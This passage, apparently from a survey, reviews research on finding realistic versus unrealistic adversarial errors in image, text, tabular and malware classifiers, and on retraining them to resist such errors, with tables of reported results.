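To measure how far the unconstrained errors were from the data distribution, the researchers kept the font and letter fixed and searched for the settings that would draw the image most similar to each altered one. That image was almost always the original. An altered image was therefore about as far from the distribution as it was from the original, so the change was almost perpendicular to the distribution.

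A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose the second pixel is 0 in every real image, and the classifier has learned the score x₁ + 10x₂, which is positive for an A. Training could not correct the weight of 10, because it has no effect on any real image. Starting from the image (1, 0), a search confined to real images must lower the first pixel by 1 to reach the boundary. An unconstrained search needs a change of only about (−0.01, −0.10), which is a tenth as long and at 84 degrees to the line of real images. Stutz and colleagues argue more generally that training makes the classifier's loss nearly constant across the real images around x, so the gradient of the loss points away from them.

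For handwriting, the researchers approximated the distribution around each image using the 50 nearest examples. Even with this crude approximation, the changes that caused unconstrained errors moved images away from the distribution almost at right angles. Errors on the distribution also existed but were significantly harder to find. They involved changes that a person could describe, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8, whereas the unconstrained changes looked like random noise.

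### Errors on the distribution follow test error

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks of the same type on between 250 and 40,000 images, five networks for each amount of data. For each network, they measured the test error and the success rate of each search, which is the share of correctly classified test images from which the search reached an error. More training data lowered both the test error and the success rate of the constrained search, but hardly changed the success rate of the unconstrained search.

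This is good evidence that plausible errors help predict performance in use. The unconstrained search alone would have given the best and worst networks about the same score, although the worst made far more mistakes on new images. The constrained search ranked them correctly. If the test images resemble those the classifier will receive, that ranking also holds in use.

Part of the result follows from the definitions, since an error on the distribution is an ordinary mistake. But the search's success rate can be much higher than the classifier's error rate. Suppose a search can try 1,000 variants of each image and the errors are scattered at random. The search would find an error for about 63 per cent of the starting images if the classifier is wrong on 1 variant in 1,000, and for about 10 per cent if it is wrong on 1 in 10,000. The search also targets difficult images regardless of how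 common they are, so a tester has to weight the errors it finds by how likely they are to occur in use.

Both searches need gradients, so a tester with black-box access cannot use them. However, the researchers also tried transfer attacks, which create the altered images using one network and then send them to another. These attacks succeeded much less often but showed the same pattern on letters and handwriting, and sending the images to the second network requires only queries.

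The other main limit is that every on-distribution search, except those on the simulated letters, used an approximate generator. On 28 by 28 pixel images of clothing, the link with test error was weaker because the generated errors did not resemble real ones closely enough. On photographs of faces, which the researchers shrank to 56 by 48 pixels, most of the supposedly on-distribution errors did not look realistic.

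The generator's quality also affected repair. Training with on-distribution errors reduced the test error for letters, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller for handwriting and largely disappeared for clothing. The researchers restored the benefit by replacing the generator with shifts, rotations and other simple transformations known to preserve the label. A tester with a poor generator may therefore do better with such transformations.

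### Training against one kind of error

Developers often try to make classifiers more robust by adding adversarial examples to the training data. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, tested whether this protects against adversarial examples made with a generator. In the table, the pixel attack is an unconstrained search, and the generator attack changes the latent code of a generative model. The last three columns give the classifier's accuracy, so a lower figure means the attack found more errors.

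| Images | Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Handwritten digits | With pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Handwritten digits | With generator attacks | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | With pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
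| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | With generator attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | With pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | With generator attacks | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

Training against one attack gave little protection against the other. After training with pixel attacks, an unconstrained search would show a large improvement, but the classifier would still fail on most generated images. The reverse is also true, so a tester worried about both deliberate attacks and ordinary use needs both unconstrained and constrained searches. Training with both attacks at once gave accuracies of about 96 per cent against each on digits, and 38 and 21 per cent on ImageNet.

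These results complicate the finding that errors on the distribution are harder to find. On CIFAR-10, the generator attack succeeded more often than the pixel attack, even against the ordinary classifier. However, the two attacks had different limits. A small change to the latent code can alter the image a lot, so the generator attack may simply have had more freedom.

In a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues limited two attacks on CIFAR-10 images to the same size of change. The first attack could alter an image only in the 500 directions in which images of its class vary most, and the second only in the 500 in which they vary least. The first reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 12 per cent and the second to 22 per cent. Errors were therefore easier to find along the main directions of variation, although staying within them does not guarantee a realistic image.

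Training on plausible errors also had inconsistent effects, raising accuracy on unaltered images from 74.7 to 78.1 per cent on ImageNet but lowering it from 91.8 to 78.9 per cent on CIFAR-10.

### Three generators with the same search

These attacks all use gradients. Many tools for testing image classifiers instead search a generator's codes using only the classifier's scores. What they find depends heavily on the generator. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three types: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it step by step, here guided by a text prompt.

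The researchers used the same evolutionary search with each generator. The search kept 25 candidates and was designed to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class relative to its confidence in the next most likely one. Each search stopped when the classifier's label first changed or after 250 rounds. Two people then judged each resulting image.

The table shows the results of 100 attempts per generator and task, using the larger of two step sizes. The first number in each cell counts changed labels, the second counts images that both people recognised as belonging to the task, and the third counts those that also kept their original class, which are the confirmed errors.

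| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99, 73, **36** | 96, 67, **42** | 87, 35, **12** |
| House numbers | 66, 26, **8** | 83, 30, **15** | 95, 22, **4** |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, **4** | 69, 22, **5** | 87, 54, **37** |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 14, 14, **9** | 85, 71, **23** | 87, 82, **46** |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 25, 20, **15** | 99, 86, **44** | 73, 73, **63** |

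Of the 1,104 changed labels, only 363 were confirmed errors. The GAN changed 432 labels, of which 129 were confirmed errors, while the diffusion model changed 429, of which 162 were. A generator's success also depended on the task. The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits, possibly because it was originally trained on colour images. The autoencoder did badly on ImageNet mainly because the classifier recognised so few of its starting images.

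Larger steps always changed at least as many labels as smaller ones, but they did not always produce more errors. On house numbers, the diffusion model changed 66 labels with small steps and 95 with large ones, but the number of confirmed errors fell from 15 to 4. The extra changes mostly produced images that people could not recognise or that now showed a different digit.

The number of queries needed to find an error also varied by task. Assuming 25 queries per round, the diffusion model needed about 360 queries per confirmed error for pizzas and about 7,900 for house numbers. The benchmark did not include an unconstrained search, so it shows which generator to choose for a task but not whether using a generator is better than changing pixels directly.

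### Searching near the boundary

A more controllable generator might avoid some of these invalid images. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, present Mimicry, which uses a type of GAN called StyleGAN. Its codes have several layers. The first layers mainly control an object's shape, and later ones control texture and colour. Mimicry works as follows:

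1. It generates an image and checks that the classifier gives it the intended label.
2. It generates a second image from the class that the classifier considered next most likely.
3. It blends the two codes, w₀ and w₁, into w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁, with a separate weight κ for each layer.
4. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights to minimise |p₁ − p₂|/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's confidences in the two classes.

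The classifier assigns the resulting image about the same probability of belonging to either class. Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad and DeepJanus, two of the tools in the 2022 human study. In the table, the first figure is the share of answers in which people recognised some class in the image, and the second is the share in which they still recognised the original class. DeepJanus cannot represent photographs.

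| Images | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97%, 46% | 79%, 36% | 83%, 69% |
| Clothing | 94%, 42% | 76%, 27% | 82%, 27% |
| House numbers | 87%, 24% | 67%, 13% | 79%, 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80%, 47% | 59%, 26% | – |
| ImageNet | 71%, 19% | 71%, 24% | – |

Mimicry produced the most recognisable images on the first four datasets. On ImageNet it did no better than Sinvad, which mostly blurred the original photograph and so left the object visible. Mimicry's blends of two classes sometimes resembled nothing familiar. The assessors saw only ten images per tool and dataset, so a few unusual images could have changed these figures considerably.

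The study scored images by their closeness to the classifier's decision boundary and did not count errors. An image near the boundary is not necessarily an error, since even a perfect classifier would be unsure about a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6. People found Mimicry's digits similarly ambiguous, with 46 per cent of answers naming the original class and 42 per cent the other one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 47 and 9 per cent. People chose the original class far more often than the other, although the classifier was evenly divided, which suggests that its boundary was in the wrong place. A tester would learn more from the CIFAR-10 images than from the ambiguous digits.

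Mimicry needs scores but no gradients, so it works with black-box access, but it is expensive. The experiments allowed 15,000 queries for each boundary image, which would have cost about $36 at 2018 prices. The generators also learned from the classifier's own training data, which an outside tester may not have.

### Holding the generator to typical images

To make the images from Mimicry's generators more realistic, Merabishvili and colleagues moved each code towards the average code, a technique called truncation, using the formula

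w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average code. With ψ = 1 the code stays the same, and with ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. For each setting, the researchers searched until they had 25 images whose labels had changed. Two people then judged whether each one was a valid example of its original class, so a "yes" confirmed both that the image was valid and that the classifier was wrong.

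The table gives the number of confirmed errors among the 25 images, the number of starting codes needed to find those images, and the average visual difference between the confirmed errors.

| Setting | Digits: errors | Digits: codes | Digits: variety | CIFAR-10: errors | CIFAR-10: codes | CIFAR-10: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 | 504 | 0.194 | 13 | 275 | 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 461 | 0.215 | 16 | 252 | 0.400 |
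| ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 455 | 0.152 | 17 | 158 | 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 448 | 0.143 | 16 | 118 | 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 161 | 0.252 | 13 | 255 | 0.421 |

Moderate truncation produced more confirmed errors from fewer starting codes. On digits, the number of codes needed per error fell from 46 to 23 at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the number of errors rose less than on digits, but the codes needed per error fell proportionally more, from 21 to 7 at ψ = 0.5. On clothing, people accepted 23 of the 25 images generated without truncation, so there was little room for improvement. With only 25 images per setting, differences of three or four errors could be due to chance.

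However, the variety of errors fell at ψ = 0.6, by 22 per cent on digits and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. These averages may understate the loss of unusual images. Suppose one normally distributed number in the code controls how far a digit leans, and a strong slant to the left lies more than two standard deviations from the average. Without truncation, about 2.3 per cent of digits have such a slant. At ψ = 0.6, the number has to start more than 3.3 standard deviations away to produce one, which happens about 0.04 per cent of the time. The tester would see about 50 times fewer strongly slanted digits and could miss a fault that affects only people who write that way.

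The adaptive setting reduces this problem by beginning without truncation and lowering ψ in steps only if a starting image fails an automatic check of the classifier's confidence. On digits, it needed the fewest codes and found the most varied errors. Of its 15 confirmed errors, 12 came from codes that a fixed rule without truncation would have discarded. On CIFAR-10, it made little difference.

Truncation can also be the search method. The simplest method in the study lowers ψ until the label changes and needs no scores. On clothing, it found 25 confirmed errors from 93 codes, compared with 23 from 431 for blending without truncation. In one digit example, the image was unrecognisable at first but became a valid digit at ψ = 0.55, just as the classifier's answer changed from right to wrong.

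### Counterfactual images that name the fault

A developer cannot tell from a count of confirmed errors what the errors have in common. Two 2023 methods used diffusion models to find errors that people could describe and then check on real images.

The first, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, looks for images on which two classifiers disagree. It starts with a text-to-image model and a prompt such as "a photograph of a waffle iron". It then adjusts the model's initial noise and its encoded version of the prompt to raise one classifier's confidence in that class and lower the other's. One of the classifiers was CLIP, which compares an image with written descriptions and here chose the ImageNet class whose name fitted best. The other was a network trained on ImageNet. The search revealed four errors by CLIP:

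| What the image showed | CLIP's label |
|---|---|
| Waffles | Waffle iron |
| A stone arch bridge | Steel arch bridge |
| A spoon on a wooden table | Wooden spoon |
| The words "space bar" against a background of space | Space bar |

In each case, CLIP seems to have matched parts of the class name without combining them correctly. Augustin and colleagues retrieved similar real images from a public collection and found that CLIP made the same errors on them. ImageNet has a separate class for stone arch bridges, "viaduct", and CLIP labelled 14 per cent of that class's validation images as steel arch bridges. The researchers edited some of these photographs until CLIP labelled them correctly. The edits suggested that CLIP was relying on the shape of the arch instead of the material.

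The same framework can show that a classifier relies on the background. Altering the water around a fireboat changed the classifier's prediction to "great white shark", although the boat was still visible and no shark had appeared.

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, started from photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified. Their method, LDCE, edits a photograph until the classifier gives the correct label, so the edit shows what the classifier had missed. To avoid adversarial noise, LDCE discards the classifier's gradient in any part of the image where it points in a very different direction from the diffusion model's gradient.

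The edits suggested that the classifier missed young bald eagles because they do not yet have white heads. It also mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. To check whether these were isolated cases, Farid and colleagues found 50 images of each kind on the internet. The classifier was wrong on 88 per cent of the eagles, 74 per cent of the spoons and 48 per cent of the sandals. They then retrained its last layer on half the images, which reduced the error rates on the other half by 40, 32 and 16 per cent. These are probably percentage points, because each test set had 25 images and each figure is a multiple of 4.

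These errors are close to ideal failure regions because each has a short description, occurs on real photographs and can be reduced by repair. But the web images do not show how often such objects appear when the classifier is in use, and LDCE needs labelled errors to start from.

Both methods also need the classifier's gradients, so neither works with black-box access, even though Farid and colleagues call theirs model-agnostic. Black-box access is enough for the final check, however. A tester who suspects that a classifier misses young bald eagles can find out by querying it once with each of 50 labelled photographs. The suspicion could come from running either method on a public classifier for the same task, although the two classifiers may not share the fault.

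### Similar accuracy, different counterfactuals

A fault in one classifier may be absent from another that is just as accurate. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) found that equally accurate classifiers can also differ greatly in how easily their decisions change. They used pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn images or text into lists of numbers (embeddings), and trained a linear classifier on top of each. They then used a gradient-based search to try to change the classifier's label by moving the embedding a limited distance.

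Two handwritten-digit classifiers with different encoders differed by only about 1 percentage point in accuracy, but by 65 points in the share of inputs whose labels the search could change. That share differed by 27 points between two chest X-ray classifiers and by 19 points between two film-review classifiers, again with almost no difference in accuracy.

One reason is the distance from each input to the decision boundary, which the researchers estimate as

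d ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖.

Here z is the embedding and g is the gap between the classifier's two highest raw scores. Suppose two classifiers both label an input correctly with a gap of 2. If each unit of movement can shrink the gap by 4 in the first classifier and by 1 in the second, the boundary is 0.5 away in the first and 2 away in the second. A search limited to a distance of 1 reaches the boundary only in the first, although the two are equally accurate on this input.

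Gemou and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear classifier. A stronger penalty on large weights moved the boundary further from the data and made labels harder to change, with almost no effect on accuracy.

The researchers also measured local data support, using the distance from the embedding to its 20th nearest example of the target class. A label was easier to change when such examples were close. This distance and the distance to the boundary together predicted the search's success better than the distance to the boundary alone, and much better than accuracy did. In one case, an ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and stopped at a distance of 11.3 from examples of 3. A version that also moved towards those examples succeeded and ended at a distance of 6.1.

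These results give testers reason not to compare classifiers by how many labels a search can change. Stutz and colleagues found that searches succeeded more often on networks with higher test error, but they compared networks of the same design and tried to keep the true class fixed. Gemou and colleagues compared different encoders and counted every changed label, whether or not it was wrong.

A changed label is more suspicious when the input is still surrounded by examples of its original class. If the input is instead close to many examples of the new class, the classifier may be right to change its answer. An outside tester cannot see the classifier's embeddings, but could use a public encoder to measure the input's distance to both classes and send the most suspicious cases to human reviewers first.

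## Tables, text and software files: realistic against unrealistic examples

A slightly altered photograph is still an image that somebody could send to a classifier, but small changes can make the values in a loan record contradictory or stop a program from running. Realistic examples are therefore harder to make for tables, text and software than for images. Whether they justify the extra work depends partly on how much they help repair the classifier, which researchers can measure by retraining it on realistic or unrealistic examples and then attacking it with realistic ones.

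### Retraining on one kind of example and testing on another

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment on three kinds of data, using equal numbers of realistic and unrealistic examples.

The text classifiers classified film reviews, detected offensive tweets and sorted news by topic. The unrealistic examples had wrong letters in important words, and the realistic ones replaced those words with synonyms. The test examples came from a second synonym method, PWWS.

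The second task was to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The unrealistic examples came from projected gradient descent, an unconstrained attack. None obeyed the rules that link the features, such as total bytes equalling the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic examples came from FENCE, which changes linked features together so the rules still hold.

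The third task was to detect malware among Windows programs. A tool called AIMED made the realistic examples by altering the program files and running each one in isolation to check that it still worked. The unrealistic examples were lists of feature values with no corresponding program.

Realistic examples took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as unrealistic ones. For malware, 1,500 realistic examples would take about 19 hours at the reported speed, while projected gradient descent would take 3 seconds. Experts also have to design realistic methods for each kind of data.

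The table shows each classifier's accuracy under the realistic attack. The unrealistic malware examples in the table are those from projected gradient descent.

| Data | No retraining | Retrained on unrealistic examples | Retrained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
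| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

On botnet traffic, training on unrealistic examples protected the classifier as well as training on realistic ones. Both gave perfect scores, so a stronger attack might reveal a difference. But realistic training reduced performance on ordinary traffic more. On the Virut data, a standard score for separating botnet traffic from normal traffic fell from 80.0 to 71.9 after realistic training and to 78.8 after unrealistic training.

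On text, training on examples with wrong letters produced 36 to 56 per cent of the improvement that training on synonyms did. The classifiers had not trained on PWWS examples, so the benefit of realistic training carried over to a new attack. However, both realistic methods replace words with synonyms, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other realistic changes, such as rewritten sentences.

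Unrealistic examples barely helped on malware, with a gain of 0.58 percentage points, or about 6 of the 1,069 test files. Realistic examples helped far more, but AIMED supplied both the training and the test examples, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise patterns specific to that tool.

### Obeying the rules without being realistic

Dyrmishi and colleagues also retrained the malware classifier on examples from an evolutionary search called MoEvA2, all of which obeyed written feature rules. One rule was that a program must import at least as many functions as there are import indicators switched on in its record. After this retraining, accuracy under the realistic attack was 75.75 per cent, slightly below the 76.25 per cent without retraining. Retraining on examples from the same search without the rules gave 75.35 per cent.

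The rules failed to make the examples realistic because they describe only feature values, and a list of values can obey every rule even if no working program would produce it. Similarly, a loan record can satisfy R = D/I and every other rule even though no real applicant has those finances. The rule-obeying examples were not much faster to produce either, at 36 seconds each compared with 45 for AIMED's working programs.

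Rules may still be useful for repair despite this result. MoEvA2 mainly changed the features that count how often each byte value occurs, and it changed them only slightly. Rule-obeying examples that varied more widely might have helped.

Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change accuracy, and neither did four times as much training on misspelled text. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number of unrealistic examples doesn't help, no larger number will, but they tested only a fourfold increase.

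### Direction, size and features changed

The researchers explain the differences between the three tasks by comparing the changes that the two kinds of example make. For direction, they use cosine similarity. If u and v are the changes that the unrealistic and realistic methods make to the same input, the similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The direction measure is 1 when the changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The size measure is the length of the change divided by the distance from the original input to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class.

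The lender example shows why an impossible record can still be useful for training. The impossible record lowers the ratio (R) from 0.30 to 0.20 without changing debt payments (D). If we divide each change by the feature's range, which was 5 for D and 1 for R in the earlier example, this is a change of (0, −0.10). Falsely entering D as 0.8 instead of 1.2, after which the lender recomputes R, is a change of (−0.08, −0.10). The cosine similarity between the two changes is 0.78. If the lender retrains its classifier to refuse the impossible record, the classifier must rely less on R, so the false entry will also become less effective.

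| Data | Similarity of direction | Size of unrealistic change | Size of realistic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

Malware stands out on both measures, which fits the explanation. However, a few extreme files may account for much of the size of 42.26. The paper gives a standard deviation of 629 for the rule-obeying examples, but this is impossible for positive numbers that average 0.02 over 1,500 files, so the 629 probably belongs to AIMED.

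Dyrmishi and colleagues point to two differences to explain why unrealistic examples worked better on botnet traffic than on text. On botnet traffic, both methods made their largest change to the same feature, a count of bytes sent through one network port. On text, the realistic examples were more spread out in the classifier's internal representation than the unrealistic ones, so training on examples with wrong letters left some areas uncovered. The difference in spread was 72 per cent for positive film reviews but only 6 per cent for inoffensive tweets. Direction and size do not explain the result, because realistic and unrealistic changes were about equally similar in direction on both kinds of data and closer in size on text.

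This explanation is based on three tasks, and the study did not separately vary the direction of the changes, their size and the features changed. A tester can still use it as a quick check before making realistic examples in bulk. A few dozen realistic examples are enough to measure whether the unrealistic ones change the same features in the same direction.

### Constrained attacks on tabular models

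In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) concluded more generally that training neural networks for tabular data on unconstrained examples "is sufficient" to defend against constrained ones. They retrained the networks on unconstrained examples, then attacked them with a search constrained by feature rules. The search first used gradients, then ran MoEvA2 on any inputs where the gradients failed. An example that broke a rule counted as a failed attack, as if the system had rejected the record.

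The results vary more than this suggests. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a later version, covers five network designs and four datasets. The table gives accuracy under the constrained attack before and after retraining, but only for the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing links or loans that borrowers failed to repay.

| Network | Phishing links | Loans | Botnet traffic | Intensive-care patients |
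|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 9% → 57% | 8% → 70% | 95% → 95% | 46% → 65% |
| RLN | 11% → 56% | 0% → 63% | 94% → 97% | 61% → 67% |
| VIME | 50% → 70% | 2% → 10% | 41% → 94% | 50% → 52% |
| STG | 58% → 90% | 54% → 12% | 95% → 95% | 64% → 45% |
| TabNet | 11% → 92% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 5% → 58% |

Half of the 20 networks improved by at least 19 percentage points, but some became useless. After retraining, TabNet recognised no bad loans even without an attack, and STG's accuracy on unaltered bad loans fell from 66 to 16 per cent. These results show that retraining on unconstrained examples often helps, but neither study tests whether it helps as much as retraining on constrained examples.

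The protection also weakened as attackers used more queries. The 2023 study gives results only for MoEvA2, a search that needs just the classifier's scores. One retrained network caught 83 per cent of phishing links when the search could make 2,500 queries per link. That share fell to 56 per cent with 10,000 queries and 40 per cent with 40,000. A tester who allowed few queries would therefore overestimate how well the retraining had worked.

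Attackers who didn't know the feature rules and prepared their examples on a substitute model never succeeded, partly because the scoring counts every invalid record as blocked. An operator that doesn't check incoming records would not have this protection.

The quality of the search mattered too. The 2024 study compared two gradient searches under the same rules. The newer one succeeded on all 132 inputs where the older one did, and on 6,597 more. A tester using the older search could have mistaken its poor performance for evidence that the rules made the classifier safe.

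### Filtering afterwards or building the rules in

A tester can enforce rules by filtering the results of an unconstrained search or by building them into the search. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared the two on fraud and credit data. They kept the dataset, classifier and size limit the same and ran three versions of a gradient search:

1. an unconstrained search;
2. the same search, with a filter that afterwards removes records that break the rules;
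3. a search that restores the rules as it goes and changes only features an attacker controls.

On loans from the company Lending Club, the filter left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the classifier's decision, while the third version found 2,832.3, about 765 times as many. The filtered result alone would have made the classifier look nearly immune. The rules for this dataset include an exact formula for the monthly instalment, and rejection works poorly for rules of this kind.

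The studies of discriminatory cases lacked a controlled comparison like this one, which strongly favours building validity constraints into the search. For a tester with black-box access, the evidence is limited because the third version used gradients, the query-only tests compared just the first two versions, and Zeng and colleagues counted changed decisions rather than confirmed errors.

A record can be valid but impossible for an attacker to produce. On a dataset of online payments, repairing records that broke the rules during the search produced more valid records that changed the decision, but restricting the search to features that an attacker controls reduced that number. Among the defences in the benchmark, retraining on adversarial examples worked best, and clipping extreme values before classification was unreliable.

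Another approach keeps the unrealistic examples but gives them less weight. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that scores a classifier's resistance to several attacks. It sets a threshold T for a plausible distance from the original record. Attacks within that distance have a weight of 1, and beyond it the weight falls linearly, reaching 0.1 at a distance of 2T.

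This discount can miss impossible records. AURORA counts a record as invalid only if its categories are malformed, for instance if someone is both married and single, and it penalizes this only when the record is already beyond the threshold. Our impossible applicant with a ratio of 0.20 has no malformed category and is close to the original, so she would probably count in full. The loss of accuracy under attack, one of the three measures in the final score, has no discount.

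### Rules mined from data

All these methods need rules. *CaFA* mines them automatically by looking for combinations of values that almost never occur together across pairs of records. It measures the share of real records that the mined rules accept and the share of deliberately broken records that they catch. The table shows the results for bank marketing data, with an older mining method in the first row.

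| Number of rules | Real records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 (older method) | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The researchers chose the set of 5,000 rules as the best compromise, but it rejects about one real customer in nine. On census data, the chosen rules reject 15 per cent of real people. As with a density cut-off, a tester who relied on either set would miss any errors that affect the people it rejects. Even the hand-written rules used to create the broken records exclude some real customers. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35, which 0.2 per cent of the bank's customers violate.

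In a small practical test, the mined rules also gave no improvement over simply changing as few features as possible. The researchers took 11 real phishing pages that a classifier had detected, altered their lists of features, and tried to turn each altered list back into a working page. They succeeded for at most 6 of the 11 pages. The rules captured broad relations between features but missed finer ones, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link. A list that differs from a real page in only two or three features is less likely to contain contradictions, so limiting the number of changes can partly replace missing rules.

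Better searches also showed that the older mined rules protect a classifier less than previous work had concluded. That work had found that attacks on phishing data succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time under these rules, but *CaFA* succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time under the same kind of rules.

Researchers now use the CaFA attack to compare types of classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples, resisted the attack better than a neural network on phishing and bank data, but clearly worse on census data. Accuracy was measured only on altered records that satisfied the mined rules, so the ranking depends partly on which records those were.

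### Accidental and chosen inputs

Researchers check rules much more often than they check plausibility. The 2025 review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* covers 53 studies that introduced or applied attacks on tabular models. All 53 measured how often the attack succeeded.

| What the study took into account | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| At least one kind of feature rule | 44 |
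| Valid types and ranges | 38 |
| Which features can change | 33 |
| Links between features | 28 |
| Plausibility | 11 |
| Whether the true class stays the same | 6 |

Some studies rely on a generative model to capture the links between features, which is risky. The review cites work in which up to 99 per cent of the records generated by such models broke the rules.

The low count for plausibility is partly deliberate, because several of the studies argue that attackers don't need it. Weighting failures by how common they are suits inputs that arise by accident, but a malicious user chooses an input because it fails. Suppose that a share a of applicants are attackers, that their chosen inputs succeed with probability s, and that honest applicants fall into the failure region F with probability P(F). The total rate of failures in F is then

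(1 − a)P(F) + a·s.

If P(F) is 1 in 100,000 and the lender receives 10,000 applications a year, all from honest people, it can expect one such error every ten years. If 0.5 per cent of applicants are attackers who succeed 90 per cent of the time, it can expect 45 a year. A density threshold would probably have removed this region from the search, and weighting by the operational distribution would have ranked it near the bottom.

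An attacker who chooses an input must still be able to produce it and get it past the operator's checks. According to the review, an income that doesn't fit the applicant's job may raise suspicion in a manual inspection. If nobody inspects the applications, the mismatch won't stop the attacker. For chosen inputs, a tester should therefore model the operator's checks instead of asking how common the input is.

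By this standard, some of the "unrealistic" examples in the 2022 study are realistic. A spelling checker removed 87 per cent of the successful examples with wrong letters, compared with 7 per cent of those with synonyms. Few honest reviewers would make those spelling errors, but anyone who wants to get an offensive tweet past a filter can type them. A tester should include them unless the filter corrects spelling first. The unrealistic malware examples are still unrealistic by this standard, because an attacker cannot send a list of feature values to a system that reads program files.

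Some researchers also question whether an attack has to preserve the true class. The review reports an argument that any possible change that achieves the attacker's aim is a threat, even if it also changes the correct label. This makes sense when the aim itself does harm, as in one study in the review that measured success by how much money a bank lost. But an applicant who really pays off her debts to get a loan achieves her aim without causing the lender a loss. A tester who drops label preservation needs another way to tell these cases apart, such as measuring the operator's loss.

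The share of inputs chosen by attackers also affects which repair is better. On film reviews, retraining on synonyms gave 7.9 percentage points more accuracy under attack than retraining on wrong letters, but 2.9 points less on unaltered reviews. Retraining on synonyms would therefore lead to fewer errors overall only if more than about 27 per cent of reviews came from attackers. Few review sites would face that many, but a spam or malware filter might.
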